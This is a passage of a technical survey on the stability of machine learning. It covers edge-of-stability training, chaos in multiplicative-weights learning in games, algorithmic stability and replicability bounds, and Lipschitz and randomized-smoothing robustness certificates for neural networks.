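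On the quartic loss, training can stay at the edge of stability without chaos. At $\eta=1.1$ the weight alternates between about 0.815 and 1.116. The curvature is 0.99 at the flatter point and 2.74 at the sharper one, on either side of $2/\eta\approx1.82$. A small difference in the weight doubles at the sharper point but shrinks to 9 per cent at the flatter one. Over the whole cycle it shrinks to 18 per cent, so the Lyapunov exponent is $\tfrac12\ln0.18\approx-0.86$ per step. The average curvature is 1.86, slightly above $2/\eta$, so sharpness that exceeds $2/\eta$ on average does not prove chaos. *Trajectory Alignment* (2023) also explains the edge of stability by a period-doubling bifurcation that creates a stable two-cycle.

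With two weights, training can also move back to the stable side. Take the loss $\tfrac12(xy-1)^2$, and let $r=xy-1$ be the error. The solutions form a curve, and the sharpness along it is $x^2+y^2$, so solutions with very unequal weights are sharp. One step of gradient descent gives

$$x'^2-y'^2 = (1-\eta^2r^2)\,(x^2-y^2).$$

If the sharpness is just above $2/\eta$, the error starts to oscillate and grow. But every oscillation brings $x^2$ and $y^2$ closer together, which lowers the sharpness. Once the sharpness falls below $2/\eta$, the oscillation dies out and training settles at a flatter solution than the one it left. Hofmann acknowledges that this model does not explain why the sharpness of real networks rises to $2/\eta$.

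Irregular motion can also be temporary. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), the training trajectories of a model whose output is a product of four weights resembled the bifurcation diagram of the logistic map before converging to a minimum near the edge of stability.

None of this proves that real training at the edge is regular. Its Lyapunov exponent depends on the whole product of Jacobians, and in a large network researchers can probe this product only by comparing nearly identical runs.

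### Training as motion on a fractal set

In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) start from the view that training at the edge of stability is chaotic. They treat training with random batches and a constant step size as a random dynamical system. Such training usually does not converge to a single weight vector, but under suitable conditions it converges to an attractor, a bounded set of weight vectors that may be fractal. They then ask how much worse the network can do on new data than on its training data at the worst point of the attractor.

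The bound grows with $\sqrt{D/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $D$ is the "sharpness dimension". $D$ is computed from the stretching factors of one training step, taken in order of size, each at its largest value anywhere on the set. Their logarithms are averaged over the random batches, and these averages are added, starting with the largest, for as long as the total stays at or above zero. $D$ is the number of terms added, plus a fraction for the next one. It can be far smaller than the number of weights, which would help to explain why very large networks do not simply memorize their data.

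The bound also contains a term for how strongly the attractor depends on the dataset, which could be large. The proof assumes that the update is twice differentiable. ReLU networks violate this assumption, although Tuci and colleagues use them in some of their tests. The first term can also be positive without chaos. In the two-cycle at $\eta=1.1$, the largest one-step stretching factor is 2.01, whose logarithm is 0.70, but the true Lyapunov exponent is −0.86. Tuci and colleagues obtain a positive exponent only under the further condition that stretching exceeds shrinking on average along the trajectory.

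In the tests, they trained a network with 12,960 weights on MNIST, using 25 combinations of step size and batch size. The sharpness dimension correlated with the gap between training and test accuracy better than the other measures they tried, while the largest stretching factor alone had a weak negative correlation. In GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, estimates of the dimension also gave the most consistent correlations across three training algorithms. These results are fair evidence that the full range of stretching factors predicts the gap better than sharpness does, but they don't provide evidence that the runs had reached an attractor or that the attractor was fractal.

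### The fractal boundary between success and failure

The boundary between training settings that lead to convergence and those that lead to divergence can also be fractal. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) repeatedly trained a network of 272 weights from the same starting point and on the same data, varying the step size of each of its two layers separately. He mapped which pairs of step sizes converged and which diverged, with 4096 by 4096 pairs in each image. He then zoomed in on the boundary, doubling the magnification about fifty times, until he reached the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

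In all six set-ups, new detail kept appearing over more than ten powers of ten in scale. The set-ups included a purely linear network, training on a single example and training with small random batches. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports fractal dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2.

The dimension of the boundary, now written $D$, determines how much it helps to set the step sizes more precisely. If we know them to within $\epsilon$, the share of settings too close to the boundary to classify is roughly proportional to $\epsilon^{2-D}$. Ten times the precision reduces that share almost sevenfold when $D=1.17$, but by less than 5 per cent when $D=1.98$.

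Sohl-Dickstein chose the regions by hand, and he points out that parts of the boundary must be smooth. If the first layer's step size is tiny, only the output layer learns, and its training is a linear regression with a known solution. A fractal boundary can also arise without a neural network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) shows that adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss can produce one if the ripple is strong enough to make the loss curve downwards in places. These results concern whether a run near the boundary succeeds. Runs well inside the convergent region may be quite insensitive to the step size, but the best settings are typically near the boundary.

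### Two routes and a period of three

When several learners adapt at once, each one changes the problem the others face. Much of the theory concerns the multiplicative weights rule, in which a learner keeps a probability for each of its strategies. After every round, it multiplies each probability by $e^{-\eta\,\text{cost}}$ and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose that $N$ drivers choose between two roads every day. A fraction $x$ takes the first road, at a cost of $\alpha Nx$ each, and the others take the second, at a cost of $\beta N(1-x)$ each. If they all follow the rule, the next day's fraction is

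$$x' = \frac{x\,e^{-\eta\alpha Nx}}{x\,e^{-\eta\alpha Nx}+(1-x)\,e^{-\eta\beta N(1-x)}} = \frac{x}{x+(1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}},$$

with $a=\eta N(\alpha+\beta)$ and $b=\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. At $x=b$ both roads cost the same and nobody gains by switching, so this is the Nash equilibrium. In the coordinate $y=\ln\frac{1-x}{x}$ the rule is simply

$$y' = y + a(x-b).$$

The slope at the equilibrium is $1-ab(1-b)$, so the equilibrium is stable when $a<2/(b(1-b))$. This bound on $a$ corresponds to the limit $2/\lambda$. Because $a$ grows with the number of drivers, it exceeds the bound at any fixed step size once there are enough drivers.

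*Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (Avramopoulos, 2014) gives an example with costs $x$ and $10(1-x)$ and a step size of 5. The equilibrium puts 10/11 of the drivers, about 91 per cent, on the first road. But the map has an orbit of period three, in which the share on the first road goes from 73.0 per cent to 99.998, then to 99.7 and back to 73.0.

In 1975 Li and Yorke proved that a continuous map of an interval with an orbit of period three has orbits of every period. It also has an uncountable set of starting points such that the orbits of any two come arbitrarily close together infinitely often and also move apart infinitely often. In the example, this variety comes from the way the map stretches two intervals. Let $A$ be the interval from 0.730 to 0.997, and $B$ the interval from 0.997 to 0.99998. One step stretches $A$ over both intervals and stretches $B$ over $A$. So for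 any list of $A$s and $B$s without two $B$s in a row, some starting point has an orbit that visits the intervals in that order. Lists that repeat lead to periodic orbits, and uncountably many lists never repeat.

A proof of Li-Yorke chaos shows only that some starting points lead to irregular motion. A stable cycle may still attract almost every starting point, as in quadratic regression, and a randomly chosen one would then never show that motion.

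*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) proves that chaos also occurs under a large family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights. If the two roads have different cost functions, the game becomes chaotic at any fixed step size when there are enough drivers or the costs are high enough. The paper also gives a game in which a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist, so a stability test at the equilibrium cannot rule out chaos elsewhere.

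Whether a learning rule becomes chaotic depends heavily on its exact form, however. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three rules that become the same differential equation as the step size shrinks. In two-strategy congestion games, multiplicative weights almost always becomes chaotic as the step size grows, while a rule that multiplies each probability by $1+\eta\cdot\text{payoff}$, rather than by an exponential of the payoff, converges at every step size $\eta$.

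### Zero-sum games and expanding volume

Cheung and Piliouras found a different argument for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The game of matching pennies is small enough to show it in full. Each player shows heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Let $p$ be the first player's accumulated payoff for heads minus that for tails, multiplied by the step size, and let $q$ be the same for the second player. Under multiplicative weights they show heads with probabilities $x=1/(1+e^{-p})$ and $y=1/(1+e^{-q})$. One round gives

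$$p' = p+\eta(4y-2), \qquad q' = q-\eta(4x-2).$$

The determinant of the Jacobian is the factor by which a step multiplies a small area in the plane of $p$ and $q$. It equals

$$1+16\,\eta^2\,x(1-x)\,y(1-y),$$

which is always greater than 1. In any bounded region of the plane, $x$ and $y$ stay away from 0 and 1, so the factor exceeds 1 by at least a fixed amount. A small disc of starting points then grows exponentially in area for as long as it stays in the region. Its diameter must grow exponentially too, and so some of its points separate exponentially.

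Cheung and Piliouras proved that learning rules can become chaotic in every nontrivial two-player zero-sum game, at any sufficiently small fixed step size. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* extends the result to a set of games with positive volume among all two-player games, so chaos does not require payoffs that sum exactly to zero.

The theorem applies to accumulated payoffs, which have no upper limit. Chaos, as defined here, requires bounded motion as well as exponential separation, so the map $x'=2x$ is not chaotic. Very different accumulated payoffs can also produce nearly identical play. With $p=20$ or $p=40$, for example, the first player shows heads almost every time. Under multiplicative weights in zero-sum games, the strategies themselves approach the boundary, where some moves have almost zero probability, and fluctuate there irregularly.

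### Smaller steps and averages

Step sizes that shrink towards zero remove steady exponential separation. In matching pennies, one round multiplies any difference in $(p,q)$ by at most $1+\eta$, so the average growth rate per round cannot stay positive if $\eta$ goes to zero. The result is stronger for the two roads, where every step brings any two starts closer together once $a$ is below 8. This is because the slope of the map in the coordinate $y$ is $1-ax(1-x)$, and $x(1-x)$ is at most 1/4. If the steps shrink slowly enough for their sum to be infinite, the drivers reach the equilibrium.

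Chaos can persist when the step size adapts but stays above a positive minimum. In *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) studied drivers who take large steps when the two roads have had similar average travel times and smaller steps when one road has been clearly better. They proved that Li-Yorke chaos still occurs in large populations under this rule. The period-three theorem does not apply because the map now changes from day to day, so they constructed the irregular starting points directly from sequences of zeros and ones.

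Another remedy is optimistic multiplicative weights, which counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before. It converges in zero-sum games, but in coordination games, where all players receive the same payoff, the optimistic version expands volume and the standard one does not.

Even when daily play is chaotic, its average can be perfectly regular. Adding up the rule for the two roads over $n$ days gives

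$$\frac1n\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}x_t - b = \frac{y_n-y_0}{an}.$$

Since $y$ stays bounded, the right-hand side goes to zero, and the average share on the first road converges to the equilibrium. Bielawski and colleagues proved this for their whole family of rules, at every fixed step size. In Avramopoulos's example, the three shares in the cycle do average 10/11. The drivers' average cost over the cycle is still about 19 per cent higher than at the equilibrium, because cost rises more on crowded days than it falls on quiet days.

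## Proofs about changing the training data

A trained predictor depends on the training examples as well as on the starting weights and the step size. To measure the effect of the examples, one can replace a single example, keep everything else fixed and see how much the predictor changes. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in its predictors. He counted neural networks, decision trees and subset selection (fitting a linear formula to only a few of the available variables) as unstable. Nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the answers of the most similar training examples, is stable. Ridge regression, which fits a linear formula with a penalty on the squares of its weights, is also stable.

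A decision tree splits the data on one variable at a time, and a tiny change in the data can alter its first split. Suppose the training data are six points in a unit square. Three are negative, at (0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.50, 0.50), and three are positive, at (0.7, 0.9), (0.9, 0.7) and (0.51, 0.49). The only single cut that separates the two groups is a vertical one at about $x=0.505$, so the tree predicts "positive" everywhere to the right of it. If the last point moves to (0.49, 0.51), the only cut that works is a horizontal one at about $y=0.505$, and the tree predicts "positive" everywhere above it. The two trees disagree on about half of the square, including places far from the point that moved.

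With nearest neighbours, replacing one training example changes at most one of the $k$ neighbours of any input. If all answers lie between 0 and 1, the prediction moves by at most $1/k$.

### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff gave the idea a precise form in 2002. Let $A(S)$ be the predictor that an algorithm $A$ produces from a dataset $S$, and let $\ell(A(S);z)$ be its loss on an example $z$. The algorithm is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if

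$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S);z)-\ell(A(S');z)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

for every example $z$ and every two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. The average is over the algorithm's own random choices.

Uniform stability limits overfitting. Suppose we replace one training example with a fresh one and retrain. The loss on the removed example rises by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, and that example is now new to the predictor. So the expected loss on new data exceeds the expected loss on the training data by at most $\varepsilon$. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) proves this for randomized algorithms.

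Regularized regression is the classic stable case. The algorithm minimizes the average loss plus a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}|w|^2$ on the weights. Assume that the loss on each example is convex (its curvature is never negative) and that its slope is at most $L$. Replacing one of $n$ examples changes the gradient of the average loss by at most $2L/n$. Because of the penalty, the gradient grows by at least $\mu$ per unit of distance from the minimum, so the minimum can move by at most $2L/(\mu n)$. The loss on any example then changes by at most $L$ times that distance, which gives Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for a replaced example:

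$$\varepsilon\le\frac{2L^2}{\mu n}.$$

With $L=1$, $\mu=0.01$ and 50,000 examples, $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.004.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Few people train until they reach the exact minimum of the loss, so Hardt and colleagues studied stochastic gradient descent itself, which computes each step from one randomly chosen example. They compared two runs that start from the same weights and pick examples in the same order, but use datasets that differ in one example.

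Suppose that the loss is convex and smooth, with curvature at most $\lambda$, and that no step size exceeds the stability limit $2/\lambda$. When both runs use the same example, the update cannot increase the distance between their weights. With probability $1/n$ they reach the example that differs, and the distance then grows by at most $2L\eta_t$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size. Adding up these increases and multiplying by $L$ gives

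$$\varepsilon\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t .$$

For $L=1$, 10,000 steps of size 0.01 and 50,000 examples, the bound is again 0.004. The sum of the step sizes, here 100, takes the place of $1/\mu$ in the previous bound. Stopping early keeps this sum small, so it stabilizes training in much the same way as a penalty on the weights.

The convexity assumption doesn't hold for neural networks. Where the loss curves downwards, an update pushes nearby weights apart, by a factor of up to $1+\eta\lambda$ if $\lambda$ now bounds the size of the curvature in either direction. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\lambda=1$, 10,000 such steps could multiply a difference by $1.01^{10{,}000}\approx10^{43}$, so the argument no longer gives a useful bound. On the loss $(w^2-1)^2/4$, a single training example can determine which minimum a run reaches if the run starts near the peak at $w=0$.

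Hardt and colleagues recover a bound for non-convex losses by making the steps shrink at least as fast as $c/t$. The possible stretching between step $t_0$ and step $T$ is then only about $(T/t_0)^{\lambda c}$. It also helps that a run usually takes many steps before it first picks the changed example. For losses between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon$ is at most of order

$$\frac{T^{\lambda c/(1+\lambda c)}}{n}.$$

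If $L$, $\lambda$ and $c$ all equal 1, the full formula gives about 0.006 for 10,000 steps and 50,000 examples. But the step size must then be 0.0001 or less by the end of training, so the theorem covers little of how people train large networks.

A missing bound does not prove instability, because the factor $1+\eta\lambda$ is a worst case for each step, and real training may rarely come near it. Uniform stability also concerns the loss, not the weights. In the example with the hump, both minima have a loss of zero, so the two runs can end far apart in weights but with equally good losses. Experiments that make tiny changes to the weights during training can measure how far runs actually separate.

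### Momentum

Training can be unstable even with a convex loss if the training rule depends on earlier steps. Many rules use momentum, which adds part of the previous movement to each new step. The best-known version for convex problems is Nesterov's accelerated gradient method. Attia and Koren (2021), in *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent*, proved that the effect of changing one training example can grow exponentially under this method, even when the loss is both convex and smooth.

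The loss function has one variable and alternates between straight stretches and short curved intervals. On a straight stretch, the run with more momentum pulls ahead. In the next curved interval, the trailing run meets a steeper slope, gains more momentum, and later overtakes the other and leads by a larger distance. At the largest step size allowed, the gap at least triples every ten steps, so a gap of 1/50,000 grows to order one in about 100 steps. It then stops growing, so this is strong sensitivity rather than chaos. On quadratic losses, where the curvature is the same everywhere, $\varepsilon$ grows only like $T^2/n$.

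Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, obtained a much milder result by averaging over random draws of the dataset and the replacement example, both from the same source. For convex smooth losses, constant momentum worsens the plain method's bound on how far the weights move on average by at most a factor of order $1/(1-m)^{3/2}$, where $m$ is the share of the accumulated momentum that each step keeps. At the common value $m=0.9$, this is about 32. The bound also requires small steps, at most about $0.0025/\lambda$ in the standard form of momentum.

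The two theorems are compatible. Attia and Koren consider the worst dataset and compute each gradient on all the examples, while Lei and colleagues compute gradients on randomly chosen examples and average over datasets. The exponential growth requires a precise pattern of curvature along the path, which random data may rarely produce. The theorem by Lei and colleagues therefore describes typical convex problems better, but it doesn't cover neural networks.

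### Why sparse methods are unstable

Some useful algorithms cannot be uniformly stable. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved this in 2011 for sparse algorithms, which use only some of the available features. They call an algorithm sparse if, whenever two features are identical, it has an optimal solution that gives one of them zero weight. They showed that for these algorithms $\varepsilon$ stays above a fixed value no matter how many examples there are.

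The lasso, a sparse form of linear regression, shows why. It minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, for example $0.2\,(|w_1|+|w_2|)$. Suppose the target is always 1 and both features equal 1 in every example except the last, whose features are (1, 0). For nonnegative weights, the penalty and the errors on all the other examples depend only on the sum of the weights, so the last example determines how that sum is split between them. The solution is $w=(0.9,\,0)$. If we change the last example's features to (0, 1), the solution becomes $(0,\,0.9)$.

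For a new input (1, 0), the prediction drops from 0.9 to 0, and the squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. The error rises by the same amount whether the training set has fifty examples or fifty million. Ridge regression would split the weight almost equally between the two features, because two medium weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight and a zero. One example can then shift the split by only about $1/n$.

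### Bagging

Breiman's general remedy for instability was to perturb the data many times, fit a predictor each time and average the results. In bagging, each predictor trains on a random selection of the examples. In *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2024), Soloff, Barber and Willett proved that bagging stabilizes any algorithm whose predictions lie in a bounded range.

They use a weaker definition than uniform stability. An algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable if, for every dataset and every test input, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the training examples would each change the prediction by more than $\varepsilon$ if we removed them. Suppose that predictions lie between 0 and 1 and that each bag contains a fraction $p$ of the $n$ examples, drawn without replacement. With enough bags, the average predictor is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable whenever

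$$\delta\,\varepsilon^2\ge\frac{1}{4(n-1)}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For 500 examples and bags of 250, the right-hand side is 1/1996. With $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.10, so at most 25 of the 500 examples can each move the prediction by more than 0.10. The same calculation for 50,000 examples gives $\varepsilon=0.01$.

The proof works because the examples' combined influence is limited. Removing example $i$ replaces the average over all bags with the average over bags without $i$, so the change depends on how strongly a bag's prediction correlates with the presence of $i$. Predictions between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4. Whether a bag contains one example is almost independent of whether it contains another, so the examples' separate contributions to this variance add up to at most about 1/4. As a result, the squares of all $n$ changes add up to at most about $\tfrac14\,p/(1-p)$.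 With half-size bags this limit is 1/4, so at most about 25 examples can each change the average by 0.10.

Soloff and colleagues also constructed an algorithm for which bagging fails once $\delta\varepsilon^2$ is about three times smaller than the guaranteed value, so no formula that holds for every algorithm can be much better. The guarantee above also depends on the number of bags. With 10,000 bags, it loosens by about 0.03 in $\varepsilon$ and 0.05 in $\delta$. With 100 bags, it loosens by about 0.30 in $\varepsilon$, which leaves little of the guarantee.

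In simulations with 500 examples and 10,000 bags, a deep regression tree and an almost unregularized logistic regression were highly unstable without bagging, but their bagged versions met the stability guarantee. A network with one hidden layer of 40 units fell only slightly short of the guarantee without bagging, and bagging made it more stable. Training even a hundred copies of a large network would usually cost too much.

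Bagging does not get around the theorem on sparse algorithms, because its guarantee allows a few examples to have a large influence. In the lasso example, half-size bags reduce the jump from 0.9 to 0.45, since only the bags containing the decisive example change. Soloff and colleagues prove that, in general, bagging cannot guarantee a worst-case change smaller than $p$, the fraction of the data in each bag. Bags containing 1 per cent of the data would keep every change below 0.01, but each predictor would learn from very few examples.

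### Testing stability from outside

Someone who lacks the compute for bagging may want to check whether the original algorithm is already stable. Some methods for putting error margins on predictions are valid only if the algorithm is stable. The obvious check is to retrain many times with one example removed and compare the predictions. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, proved that such checks can certify very little when data are limited.

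The tester may run the algorithm on any datasets, real or invented, but may not look at how it works. An algorithm now counts as stable if removing one of $n$ random examples changes the prediction at a random new input by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. The test must be reliable for every algorithm and every source of data, so it may certify an unstable algorithm with probability at most $\alpha$. If the tester has $N$ labelled examples, and the features and answers can take infinitely many values, the chance of certifying a stable algorithm is at most

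$$\alpha\left(\frac{1-\delta^*}{1-\delta}\right)^{N/n},$$

where $\delta^*$ is the true probability of a large change.

When $\alpha=\delta=0.1$ and the algorithm is perfectly stable ($\delta^*=0$), a tester with only as many examples as the algorithm trains on has at most an 11 per cent chance of certifying it. A test that ignored the data and certified algorithms at random one time in ten would do almost as well. With 20 times as many examples, the limit rises to 82 per cent. A simple test reaches this limit by splitting the data into 20 separate training sets, removing one example from each, and certifying the algorithm only if no prediction changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

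Resampling the same data cannot improve on this, because an unstable algorithm could behave exactly like a stable one unless the training data contain one particular value, which makes it return a corrupted predictor. If that value is rare but possible, it can make the algorithm unstable even though the tester almost certainly never tries it. Knowing that the algorithm returns only simple predictors, such as linear formulas, hardly helps, since the procedure that chooses the formula may still be arbitrarily complicated.

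If the data can take only finitely many values, a tester could in principle try them all. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extended the limit to this case and to testers with limited computing power. If the training runs use $B$ examples in total, the same formula applies with $B/n$ as the exponent, so with enough computation for two full training runs, the limit in the example above is 12 per cent. More computation makes up for scarce data only if the tester can search nearly all possible values. This is infeasible even for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, which have about $10^{1888}$ possible values.

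These limits apply only to tests that treat the algorithm as a black box. Hardt and colleagues proved stability without such a test by analysing the update rule itself.

### Replicability

A second research team would normally collect an entirely new dataset, not change one example in the old one. Uniform stability guarantees little in this case, because replacing 50,000 examples one at a time, with a bound of 0.004 for each, allows the loss to change by as much as 200. In 2022 Impagliazzo, Lei, Pitassi and Sorrell proposed a stricter requirement. An algorithm is $\rho$-replicable if two runs with the same internal random numbers, on independent samples from the same source, return exactly the same predictor with probability at least $1-\rho$.

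Without shared random numbers, an algorithm can fail to be replicable even on a simple yes-or-no question. Suppose it must decide whether a coin is biased towards heads. As the coin's true chance of heads rises, the chance that the algorithm answers "yes" rises continuously from near 0 to near 1. For some coin in between, the chance of a "yes" is one half, so two independent runs on that coin disagree half the time.

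Shared randomness makes such disagreements rare for every coin. Both runs can round their estimates of the chance of heads to a grid with a spacing of 0.02, shifted by a random amount that they share. If each run tosses a fair coin $n$ times, their estimates differ by about $0.56/\sqrt n$ on average. The runs disagree only if a rounding boundary falls between the estimates, which has a probability of about $28/\sqrt n$. Keeping this probability below 1 per cent takes about 8 million tosses per run, whereas 10,000 are enough to estimate the chance of heads to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence.

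Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that a need for extra data is unavoidable. To tell a coin whose chance of heads is $\tfrac12-\tau$ from one with $\tfrac12+\tau$, a replicable algorithm needs on the order of $1/(\tau\rho)^2$ tosses, where $\rho$ is the permitted chance that two runs disagree. An ordinary algorithm needs on the order of $1/\tau^2$. For each choice of the random numbers, some chance of heads between $\tfrac12-\tau$ and $\tfrac12+\tau$ makes the algorithm equally likely to give either answer. With $n$ tosses, runs also disagree often on coins whose chance of heads is within about $1/\sqrt n$ of that value. These coins make up about $1/(\tau\sqrt n)$ of the range, and this share cannot be much larger than $\rho$. Halving $\rho$ therefore quadruples the number of tosses needed.

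Some problems that are easy for ordinary algorithms cannot be learned replicably from any finite sample. One is learning an unknown cutoff on a continuous scale, such as the temperature above which a machine fails. An ordinary algorithm can choose any cutoff between the hottest success and the coldest failure. Bun and colleagues (2023) linked replicability to differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the output. Alon and colleagues had proved in 2019 that no differentially private algorithm can learn such cutoffs for every distribution of the data, so no replicable algorithm can either.

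## Guarantees and impossibility theorems for trained networks

A network's weights are fixed after training, so researchers can try to prove properties of that particular network. A certificate is a proof that, for a given input, no change smaller than a stated radius alters the network's answer. An attack searches for a small change that causes a mistake. Finding one proves that the network is unstable, but a failed search doesn't prove stability because it may have missed such a change.

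The simplest certificates combine the Lipschitz constant $L$ with the margin $m$, the gap between the network's highest score and its second highest. If the input moves by a distance $r$, the list of scores moves by at most $Lr$. Two scores can move in opposite directions, so the gap between them shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,Lr$. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

$$r<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

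With a margin of 3 and $L=1$, the radius is 2.1. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out that the constant $L$ alone is uninformative for a classifier. Multiplying every score by ten makes both $L$ and the margin ten times larger, so the radius and the classifier's answers stay the same.

### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, also called the matrix's norm, and ReLU's constant is 1. Ten linear layers of norm 1.5 therefore give a bound of $1.5^{10}\approx58$, which reduces the radius in the example from 2.1 to 0.037. The bound also grows with depth in residual networks. A layer that adds an update with constant 0.5 to its input has a constant of at most 1.5, so ten of them also give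 a bound of about 58.

Small inaccuracies in each layer's constant multiply in the same way. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) found that earlier papers had used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose steepest slope is 1/4. Over ten layers, this error makes the bound about a million times too large.

Even with exact factors the product can be too high. Take the network

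$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)=|x|.$$

Its two weight matrices, $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, each have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of their norms is 2. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, because the two units are never active together.

Semidefinite programming, a method for optimizing under the condition that some quadratic expression is never negative, finds the true value here. Suppose the input moves by $d$ and the outputs of the two units move by $h_1$ and $h_2$. The slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so $h_1$ has the same sign as $d$ and is no larger, which means that $h_1(d-h_1)\ge0$. The second unit receives $-x$, so $h_2(-d-h_2)\ge0$. Now

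$$d^2-(h_1+h_2)^2=(d-h_1+h_2)^2+2h_1(d-h_1)+2h_2(-d-h_2).$$

No term on the right is negative, so the output never moves farther than the input. For a larger network, solving the program finds the multipliers (both 2 here) that prove the smallest possible $L$. But the program's matrix has a row for every unit, so the computation required rises steeply with the size of the network.

A local bound covers only a small region around one input. Near $x=3$, the second unit of the example receives about −3, so its output stays at zero. Leaving that unit out, even the simple product gives the correct value of 1. In a large network, many units stay on or off throughout a small region, which makes the bound much tighter, but the bound has to be recalculated for every input.

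### Self-attention

Self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves. A layer with three tokens, each a single number, is enough to see why. Let the tokens be $0$, $R$ and $-R$, and let all the learned matrices equal 1. The layer replaces the first token, $x_1$, with an average of all three, in which token $x_k$ has a weight proportional to $e^{x_1x_k}$. At $x_1=0$ the weights are equal. A small increase in $x_1$ moves weight from $-R$ to $R$, and the average changes at a rate of

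$$\frac{2R^2+1}{3}.$$

This is 67 for $R=10$ and 6,667 for $R=100$, so no constant covers every $R$.

Self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if no token vector is longer than $R$. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves an upper bound on this constant that grows with the square root of the number of tokens. With weight matrices of norm 1, $R=10$ and 1,000 tokens, the explicit formula that Luo and colleagues quote gives a bound of about 11,000 for a single layer. On real text, the constant measured in the language models BERT and GPT-2 grew only with the fourth root of the number of tokens, so a text sixteen times as long doubled it. Specially built inputs did produce square-root growth.

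*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the unbounded case matters little in practice because a model's possible inputs are finite and therefore bounded. That is correct, but multiplying a factor of 11,000 per layer over dozens of layers gives a bound too large to be a useful certificate.

The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 at temperature 1, meaning that its output changes by at most half as much as its input. The constant falls as the temperature rises, so when a model reads its own continuous output, a high enough temperature can make the loop converge.

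### Networks built for certification

One can also design a network whose simple product is close to the true value. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length and so have norm 1. The nonlinear function takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. To combine neighbouring parts of an image, the network shifts some features by one position instead of using attention. An ordinary training step would make the matrices non-orthogonal, so each update multiplies the matrix by a small rotation.

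The table gives results for three standard sets of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate for the stated radius. Colour values run from 0 to 1.

| Images | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
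| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The ImageNet networks have two billion weights, and Hu and colleagues trained a separate one for each radius. The results were the best for this kind of certificate, but the radii are small. A distance of 0.14 allows a change of 36 of the usual 255 levels in one colour value, or of two-thirds of a level in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

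The guarantee also lowers ordinary accuracy. An uncertified classifier that *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used as a component reaches 88.6 per cent on ImageNet, against 57.0 per cent for the certified classifier. Larger networks may close some of the gap. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent.

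### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant and works with any classifier, because it replaces the classifier's single answer with a vote. It makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in each copy, classifies the copies, and returns the most frequent answer. The certificate applies only to the vote, so the original network may be as unstable as before.

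Suppose there are two classes, and a noisy copy gets the winning answer with probability $p$. Among all classifiers with this $p$, the easiest to overturn has a flat boundary at right angles to the change in the input, because a given shift then carries the most probability across it. In this worst case the boundary lies at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below a given value and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. A shift of $r$ towards the boundary lowers the winning probability to

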